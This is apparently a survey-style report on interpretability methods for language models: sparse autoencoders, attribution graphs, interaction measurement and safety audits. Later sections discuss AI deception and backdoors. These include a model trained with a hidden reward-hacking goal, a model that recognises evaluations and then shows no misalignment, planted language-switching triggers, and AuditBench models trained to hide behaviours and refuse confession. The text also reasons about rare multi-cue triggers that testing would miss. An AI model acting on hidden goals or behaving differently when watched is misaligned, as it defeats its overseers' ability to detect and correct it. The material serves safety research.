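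A limit on active latents also discourages an SAE from representing anything present on most tokens. Suppose an activation always records the token's position in the text. A latent for position would use one of the 60 places on every token, so training may favour leaving it out. A linear map could then easily predict the missing part. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents.

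Without such a channel, an SAE can use dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. Some SAEs are not very sparse even on average. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using their lightest sparsity penalty. About 1,290 latents were active on a typical token, so the average latent was active on 8% of tokens. The activation has only 2,304 dimensions, less than twice the number of active latents.

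### Dictionaries with random parts

If SAEs find a model's real concepts, they should clearly outperform dictionaries that cannot learn them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with three restricted SAEs:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions stay at random values, while the encoder trains normally.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.
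- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on standard benchmarks. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment. Causal editing changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

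The best restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained one, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single restricted SAE achieved all of these scores, as the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
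| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions if random directions score nearly as well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size inflates probing scores, because almost any concept will match some of the 73,728 latents by chance.

Another weakness of the editing benchmark is that an edit that does nothing scores about one half, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on probing, which is chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The near-ties on editing in Llama-3-8B and in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B are all close to one half, so they are weak evidence about the features.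 The tie at layer 12 is more informative.

The results are weaker evidence that the learned features are meaningless. A soft-frozen direction can still change a lot during training. If it keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, it can still reach 0.6 with an unrelated concept, about thirty times the typical value for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Its encoder also trains freely. The frozen encoder is the most direct test of whether latents learn what to respond to, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

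One experiment trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations with known concepts, each represented by a direction. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all for common concepts. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Because the activations were additive and sparse by construction, this shows that an SAE can miss the correct sparse description even when one exists. However, the activations had unusually many active concepts for their number of dimensions, so SAEs may recover more directions in language models.

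### Noisy benchmarks and unstable latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much benchmark scores vary when the same SAE is evaluated with different random seeds. For single runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, two probing scores must be at least 0.035 apart to be reliably different, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.69 could be noise. Interpretability scores must be at least 0.016 apart, so the fully trained SAE's lead of 0.03 is probably real, if the noise was similar in both studies.

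Scores on the single-latent probing benchmark partly track how well SAEs recover the true directions. On artificial data with known concepts, Chanin found a rank correlation of 0.70 between the two. Other benchmarks did much worse. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The interpretability and causal editing benchmarks have no equivalent check because they require real text or a real language model.

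Two SAEs can both score well and still learn different latents. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million activation vectors and compared them with references trained on 500 million. Even the smallest training set gave similar reconstruction quality and scores on several benchmarks. The researchers counted a latent as a match if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. In Gemma-2-2B, 2% of a BatchTopK SAE's latents matched with 5 million training vectors, and 29% matched with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28% and 47%.

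Without the similarity threshold, the BatchTopK SAE's encoder and decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of latents even at 5 million vectors. But some of these matches may only reflect a shared starting point. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the two latents have the same index number, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random directions. In one of these pairs, the first latent responds to the word "average" and the second to mathematical formatting.

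A count of interactions among SAE latents may therefore change with the training run. This instability could be harmless if different latents describe the same underlying structure, just as different coordinate axes can describe the same plane. As evidence for this, Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents cluster in subspaces that recur between runs.

### Concepts that form curves

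*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason for the instability. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours, ages and temperatures form other smooth shapes, or manifolds. Moving an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday smoothly changes the model's output probabilities, so these shapes affect behaviour.

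An SAE could represent the loop of days with a small fixed group of latents whose strengths together give the position on the loop, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It could instead use a separate latent for each day, which they call shattering. In a third arrangement, dilution, many overlapping latents cover the loop and no small group accounts for all of it.

Tests of five sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs found mostly dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. When representing calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that activated for years with the same final digit and others that represented the decade. Different training runs could divide the same manifold differently, which would explain why individual latents often fail to recur across runs.

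These findings challenge the assumption that each concept has a single direction, but not the assumption that concepts add. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as a sum of points on a few manifolds:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),$$

where $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is the position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. They use this additive model as a working assumption and do not test it against alternatives.

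Dilution can make interactions look more complicated than they are. Suppose three latents together represent Wednesday, and a later neuron responds only when their combined strength exceeds a threshold that no two of them can reach. Ablating the latents reveals a third-order interaction, although the neuron is responding to a single concept. Merged latents, such as "digits in base64", hide interactions instead.

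To find latents that belong to the same manifold, Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be +1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 otherwise. The probability of a pattern of active latents is then

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j\Bigr).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active, so dense latents do not appear related to every other latent. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The method recovered known groups, such as colours and temperatures, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

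These couplings describe which latents occur together, not how they jointly affect the output. They also cover only pairs, so if three latents are related by parity and any two look independent, every coupling between them is zero.

### Dictionaries with interaction terms

Some concepts may combine in ways that a sum cannot represent. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can add its "star" and "coffee" directions, but the result is the same whether the text is about the company or merely mentions a star and some coffee. The SAE could learn a separate "Starbucks" latent, but that would hide the connection to the other two concepts.

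PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds squared and cubed terms to the decoder:

$$\hat x=b+Az+\lambda_2C_2(u* u)+\lambda_3C_3(u* u* u),\qquad u=U^{\top}z.$$

Here $z$ contains the latents' strengths, $u$ typically contains 64 weighted sums of them, and $*$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. If latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, each entry of $u * u$ contains a term proportional to $z_iz_j$. This lets "star" and "coffee" together add a direction that neither adds alone. Each entry also contains terms in $z_i^2$, so a single latent's effect can be nonlinear in its strength. Sharing 64 sums keeps the number of parameters manageable, since 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs.

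Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four models of up to 2 billion parameters, using three SAE designs for each. PolySAE's probing F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, were about 8 percentage points higher on average. The gain was about 12 points in GPT-2 Small but only 3 in Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. Because probing is noisy and random dictionaries score well on it, the Gemma-2-2B result is weak evidence of better features.

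PolySAE did not improve reconstruction overall. Its error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal to two decimal places in two. PolySAE can reproduce any ordinary SAE by setting $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to zero, so if missing products of latents caused much of the reconstruction error, the extra terms should have reduced it. This is modest evidence that activations are close to additive, but the extra terms may also have failed to help because 64 shared sums are too few or because the more complex decoder is harder to train.

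The learned interactions seem to capture more than word frequency. Their strength had almost no correlation with how often two latents were active together (0.06), while the covariance between an ordinary SAE's latents correlated strongly with it (0.82). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated 8,550 of 70,000 interacting pairs (12%) as highly interpretable. Judging whether 12% is high would require the rate for randomly chosen pairs.

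In a steering test on GPT-2 Small, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" led the model to complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions promoted the intended word more than an ordinary SAE's in 21 of 27 such combinations. But Koromilas and colleagues steered with the sum of two individual decoder directions and left out the product term, so the experiment supports PolySAE's individual directions more than its interactions.

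PolySAE's products also describe only how latents form an activation. Later layers can add interactions of their own, whichever decoder the researcher uses.

### Sparse circuits without a dictionary

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE latents. The researchers studied subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". When they set all but about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it.

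Two changes explain why these results differ from earlier work. Researchers had often measured the MLP's output, where each entry mixes contributions from many neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better attribution method, RelP, which needs only one backward pass. With the older method, neurons still looked less sparse than SAE latents, so the apparent size of a circuit depends partly on the attribution method used to find it.

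Like attribution graphs, RelP treats attention weights and normalisation as fixed. It also divides the credit for a product equally between its two factors. The final test ablates neurons together in the original model, so it does not rely on these assumptions.

But that test measures the size of the circuit, not how its neurons combine. A circuit of 200 neurons would pass whether each neuron contributed 1/200 of the effect or the behaviour required all 200 at once. The test uses only two of the $2^{200}$ possible subsets, one with the whole circuit intact and one with it ablated.

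The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce just over 80% of the behaviour. The task was also simple, and all the sentences followed a few templates, so average activations could preserve whatever the sentences had in common. The tests also left all attention heads in place. Finding a small circuit for choosing between singular and plural therefore does not imply that open-ended behaviour has small circuits.

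Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and selected 23 with clear descriptions, which formed six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of one group at a time altered the model's top answer for five of the six. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These individual effects are strong, but the experiment did not measure whether the groups interact.

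| Work | What it tests | Kind of sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | How much of an activation a few latents can reconstruct | Activations |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Whether benchmark scores depend on learned latents | Activations, indirectly |
| Bhalla and colleagues | How many latents an SAE uses for one curved concept | Activations |
| Koromilas and colleagues | Whether products of latents help describe an activation | Activations, and interactions within them |
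| Arora and colleagues | How many neurons and edges one behaviour needs | Circuits |
| Ma and colleagues | Whether single and pairwise effects predict joint ablations of latents | Interactions, among 16 latents at a time |

The same joint ablation would work on neurons. A circuit of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs, so a researcher could ablate random subsets of the circuit, fit single and pairwise effects, and check the predictions on new subsets. Detecting large ANDs would again require lighter ablation.

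## Evidence from production models

Researchers have also applied these tools to production models, mainly to explain particular answers and look for unwanted behaviour. Most of this work was not designed to measure interactions, so its evidence about them is indirect.

### One answer traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". After grouping latents with similar meanings, the researchers found a two-step path. Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and these combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". A second path runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

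They then tested the graph in the original model by setting each group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group, left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made it give answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

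These results are good evidence that the model identifies the state before it names the capital, but much weaker evidence about how "Texas" and "capital" combine, because a purely additive model could produce the same answers. Suppose the Texas group adds 2 to the logits of Austin and Houston, the capital group adds 2 to Austin and Sacramento, and the California group adds 2 to Sacramento and Los Angeles, and that suppressing a group reverses the sign of its contribution.

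| Intervention | Austin | Houston | Sacramento | Los Angeles | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Austin |
| Suppress Texas | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Sacramento |
| Suppress capital | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | Houston |
| Replace Texas with California | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 | Sacramento |

The groups in this invented model don't interact, yet its answers change in the same way as Claude's. Distinguishing it from an AND would require measuring the logit of "Austin" with both groups intact, with each removed alone, and with both removed.

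Some intervention results are also weaker tests of the graph than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their perturbed values up to a chosen layer, so some direct effects before that layer match the graph by construction. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important check.

### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successes, and even those captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In poems, they found latents for a planned rhyme in about half of the cases they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan. Anthropic also says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation on short, simple prompts, and that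 understanding the result takes a few hours.

Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage in their 18-layer research model with two scores. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from latents or prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. The cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents averaged 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Ordinary per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

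Path length explains most of this gap. Paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. If each step preserves a share of influence equal to the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are $0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$, close to the measured values. By the same calculation, a chain of ten steps would preserve only 11% of the influence, so the graphs probably explain long chains of internal reasoning much worse than short ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder had a larger reconstruction error than the research model's, which suggests lower coverage at each step.

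The shorter paths that a cross-layer transcoder produces can also hide interactions. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders give a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this path into latents in the first layer. The longer graph includes Copenhagen and Denmark latents that strengthen one another, and the shorter graph omits this feedback. If the original model has the same feedback, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

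Pruning then removes most of what remains. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared four settings, counting everything they pruned as error:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Influence is concentrated in a few nodes but has a long tail. The 55 nodes at the default setting give a score of 0.70, and the next 181 add only 0.17. This supports the assumption that few components matter, at least on this prompt. But the score cannot be used to tell whether the nodes in the tail matter in combination.

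The number of nodes also depends on how finely the transcoder divides concepts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no latent active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specialised latents, so a larger transcoder could make the same computation appear to involve more parts. Researchers deal with this by grouping related latents by hand, which Ameisen and colleagues concede probably loses information.

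Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so some of their explanations omit the main step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that is active on the tokens after "(B)". It does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Researchers later found three latents that mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they matter. Anthropic researchers have since extended attribution graphs by attributing attention scores to pairs of latents, one at each position, which recovers second-order interactions within a single head. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads, so explaining each head separately could still be misleading.

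The graphs also predict the effects of perturbations less accurately across more layers. Ameisen and colleagues made the same perturbation in the original model and in its linear version. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### A hidden goal and its contexts

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One latent represented these biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of the same texts without conversation formatting.

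The biased behaviour depended on this latent, several related ones and the topic. In one conversation, the model wrote a one-line poem and then began an unrequested rhyme about the task. In the graph, latents for reward-model bias and for poetry jointly activated latents for adding an extra passage. Suppressing the bias latents reduced the probability of the rhyme from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, 42% of sampled answers told the user to call the emergency services after witnessing a crime, and 56% encouraged voting. Suppression reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

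This pattern resembles an AND between a permanently active goal and a suitable topic, although separate suppression experiments cannot confirm it. If it is an AND, it was a favourable case for sparse methods, because the goal was active in every conversation and researchers could find it without knowing which topics mattered. The same study also found redundancy. The model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mainly through pathways that did not involve the bias latents, but suppressing those latents still changed the answer to "vegetables".

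### Four words in a trolley problem

The clearest example of an input interaction in a production model comes from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Butler and colleagues gave it a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley to save some people when doing so kills others. They had removed the moral dilemma, so "True" was clearly the right answer, but the model chose it only 8% of the time.

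SHAP identified individual instances of "trolley" as the main cause of the error, but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" barely changed the model's answer. SPEX found a strong interaction among four words: two instances of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

The replacements show that "trolley" alone was a poor explanation, but they do not establish an interaction of order four. If the error required all four exact words, replacing "trolley" would have been enough to fix it. Two other explanations fit the results better:

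- "Pulling" and "lever" cause the error, and "trolley" contributes little. The interaction could then have order two.
- Any of several familiar words is enough to remind the model of the standard dilemma. The words then form an OR, and the error disappears only when all of them are gone.

A third explanation is that the model may treat "tram" as nearly the same as "trolley", so the swap leaves an interaction between concepts intact. SPEX masks words, while the follow-up test replaced them, so the two procedures may not reveal the same interaction. There are only 16 combinations of keeping or replacing each of the four words. Sampling 100 answers for each would take 1,600 model calls and would distinguish between the first two explanations.

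One prompt is enough to prove that single-word scores can mislead in a production model, but not to estimate how often they do, especially since Butler and colleagues chose a prompt with a striking failure. Their example also shows that researchers can search for input interactions in a commercial model without access to its weights.

### Why laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In 2025 the team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and gave SAE research lower priority (*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) announced a wider shift to problems directly relevant to safety, with progress measured on concrete test tasks.

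Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the reasons in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. SAEs worked well when researchers did not know what was happening inside a model and wanted unexpected hypotheses. When they already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, two simpler tools, linear probes and steering vectors, did better. A linear probe classifies an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. Researchers add steering vectors to activations to change behaviour.

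Nanda's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misalignment rate in tests was 0%, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt describing a test and on one describing a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations during the evaluations. The model then seemed to stop treating them as tests. Nanda thinks attempts at near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this success.

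The success of such simple tools does not mean the underlying computation is simple. Suppose early layers detect a test from a complicated combination of fifty cues and write the result along one direction. A probe or steering vector works on that direction regardless of how many cues interact to produce it. Both methods require a linear result and researchers who know what to look for. Likewise, the poor performance of SAEs on known concepts shows that they were less useful than probes, which have the advantage of labelled examples, but it is not evidence that interactions are dense.

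Partial coverage is a bigger problem for behaviours that depend on large combinations. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's position as a hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other techniques. If a behaviour occurs only when ten concepts are all present, and a tool detects each one independently 90% of the time, it detects all ten only about 35% of the time.

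Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to decompose models into interpretable components and describe how those components interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that investigators of real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems, need to establish what a model was responding to when it acted.

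### Translating activations into text

Lindsey reports more progress with tools that translate internal activity into words. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one such tool. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to reduce the reconstruction error. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated these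 findings with independent methods.

Unlike an SAE, a written description does not have to express an activation as a sum of fixed directions, and it can state a condition such as "if the user is a tester". But the method is still trained to reconstruct activations, so it shares two weaknesses with SAEs. A description can omit a concept that changes the activation only slightly, because the omission adds little to the reconstruction error. Even an accurate description of what an activation contains does not show how later layers combine that information.

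The Jacobian lens, another recent tool, is closer to the additive methods. It reads out concepts from a middle layer using derivatives, which describe how small changes there affect later activity, averaged over many text positions. If a concept raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it interacts strongly with context. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters and gives less weight to clusters with poor readouts. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably but is still a single linear map at each layer.

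### What the safety assessments establish

These methods now contribute to decisions about powerful models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning present across most situations. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low, but acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

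Pervasive misalignment should affect responses to many test prompts, so researchers have many chances to detect it, even with crude tools. Context-dependent misalignment may appear only when particular circumstances interact, so typical prompts provide much less evidence about it.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public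 version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It covers the whole safety argument, not interpretability in particular. But if internal methods could already rule out dangerous hidden behaviour, the argument would not need to depend so heavily on what the models cannot do.

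### The missing measurement

None of this work reports what share of a production model's output variance is explained by interactions of each order, which would be the most direct test of the structural priors. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku measure influence along paths, and the published account of the GPT-4o mini case describes one strong interaction. Probes, steering vectors and written descriptions do not measure this share either. The largest models in the studies of input interactions described earlier have 72 billion parameters and open weights.

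Measuring interactions between inputs would need only the ability to run a model many times on masked versions of a prompt. It is easiest if the provider returns the probabilities of possible answers, but sampled answers can be enough. Suppose a researcher records one yes-or-no answer for each of 5,000 random masks. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 1/4, so each estimated Fourier coefficient has a standard error of at most

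$$\sqrt{\frac{1/4}{5000}}\approx0.007.$$

A coefficient that changes the probability of "yes" by four percentage points would be easy to detect, even among thousands of candidates. Detecting smaller coefficients would take more samples, and random masks would still miss ANDs of many inputs. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, each run should also generate new reasoning so that the model cannot copy its earlier conclusion.

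Measuring interactions between a model's internal components requires reading and changing its activations. Developers of closed models can do this, but most outside researchers cannot. The measurements can take little computation. Ma and colleagues used 384 combinations of latents per prompt, and a developer that already has a dictionary for its model could repeat their experiment on thousands of prompts. Outside researchers could do the same if a developer ran the ablations they chose and returned only the output probabilities, which would not reveal the weights.

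### Would larger models be sparser?

Some evidence suggests that larger models have parts that are easier to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and many blamed superposition. Cammarata attributes the problem mainly to the network's architecture and weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements and no change to model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

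Goodfire also tested language models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the models' prediction loss by only 2.9%. The writer notes that nobody outside the major laboratories knows whether such results apply to the laboratories' unpublished architectures, but thinks at least some should.

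Both findings concern individual neurons, not the interactions between them. If a token produces 100,000 neuron activations, the remaining 8% still form about 32 million pairs. Average loss can also stay low when a rare behaviour disappears, because that behaviour affects very few tokens.

Shared concepts are a better reason to expect simpler interactions. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more representations across languages than a smaller, less capable model does. Once a model has one latent for a concept in any language, later layers can respond to that latent instead of combining separate cues from each language. A high-order interaction among the inputs then becomes a simple effect of one internal component. Qin and colleagues found that low-order interactions become more stable as models get larger, which is consistent with this expectation.

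Other changes favour more complex behaviour. Longer training can help a model learn combinations that have no simpler parts to guide it, as in Abbe and colleagues' experiments. Better reasoning without written steps lets a model combine more facts before it produces any text. Parallel mechanisms may also create more redundancy. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways in almost every prompt they studied, some cooperating and others competing. Ablating one component at a time can miss pathways that substitute for one another.

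These trends are compatible because a more capable model could depend on larger combinations of inputs while computing each combination through clearer intermediate concepts. Masking parts of its prompt would then reveal denser, higher-order behaviour than in a small model, while ablating well-chosen internal components would reveal simpler behaviour.

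## Safety-relevant behaviours that could fall outside the assumptions

Dense or high-order interactions matter for safety only if dangerous behaviour depends on them. A model might misbehave only when several cues appear together, or it might show a slight bias in every answer. A tool that finds one kind of behaviour can miss the other, so the table sorts behaviours by how they depend on their causes.

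| Form of dependence | Assumption it can break | What researchers have observed | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several cues needed together | Important combinations are small or show up in their parts | Planted triggers of a few words | Triggers made of many ordinary circumstances |
| Parity-like or cryptographic condition | Small combinations point to larger ones | A theoretical result | Whether anyone has planted one |
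| Many weak contributions | Few components matter | Planted habits such as flattery | How diffuse naturally learned dispositions are |
| Many cues weighed over a long task | Few inputs matter, in small combinations | Models misjudging whether a system was real | Whether the cues interact, and at what order |

### Triggers that need several cues

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model is trained to show only in response to a trigger. Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, has two harmless backdoors. One Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German.

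*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) examined the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter version, which reads the trigger's three words as nine tokens. The trigger worked on 98.9% of prompts with the words in their original order, about 96% in each of four other orders, and 70% with the order reversed. With the nine tokens scrambled across the words, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. The paper concludes that the model assembles each word from its tokens and then combines the words, largely regardless of order, as long as all three are present. The trigger condition is therefore close to a logical AND of the three words.

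Input search can easily find a three-word trigger if the prompt contains it. With words as features, the AND has order three, and one random mask in eight keeps all three words. With tokens as features, the AND could have order nine, above SPEX's usual limit of five. But masking only removes words, so it cannot reveal a trigger that isn't in the prompt. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 20 trillion sets of three.

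Kulumba and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that combine the words. They replaced the trigger with noise, then restored each of 128 early heads separately. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. They suggest that many heads' contributions add up. However, restoring heads one at a time cannot distinguish this from an AND, in which each head does little unless the others also work.

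A trigger made of ordinary circumstances would be harder to find than a rare phrase. Suppose a behaviour requires five cues, such as a certain kind of tool and a certain kind of user, and each cue occurs independently in a tenth of conversations. All five then occur in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. This is conjecture, since the planted behaviours that researchers have audited mostly depend on simpler conditions.

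### Audits of planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of such models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

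| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second language model to write varied prompts for the investigator, and none of them read activations. Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. On those targets, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. When training against confession was stronger, they reduced success by three to four percentage points.

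Activation-based tools can miss a behaviour that appears only under a specific condition. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and no activation-based tool helped the investigator find this. When the investigator made the model write user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the audits succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The SAE tool and several others had read activations on 50 generic prompts, which probably never triggered the condition. If so, these tools failed because the prompts lacked the cue, regardless of the order of the interaction.

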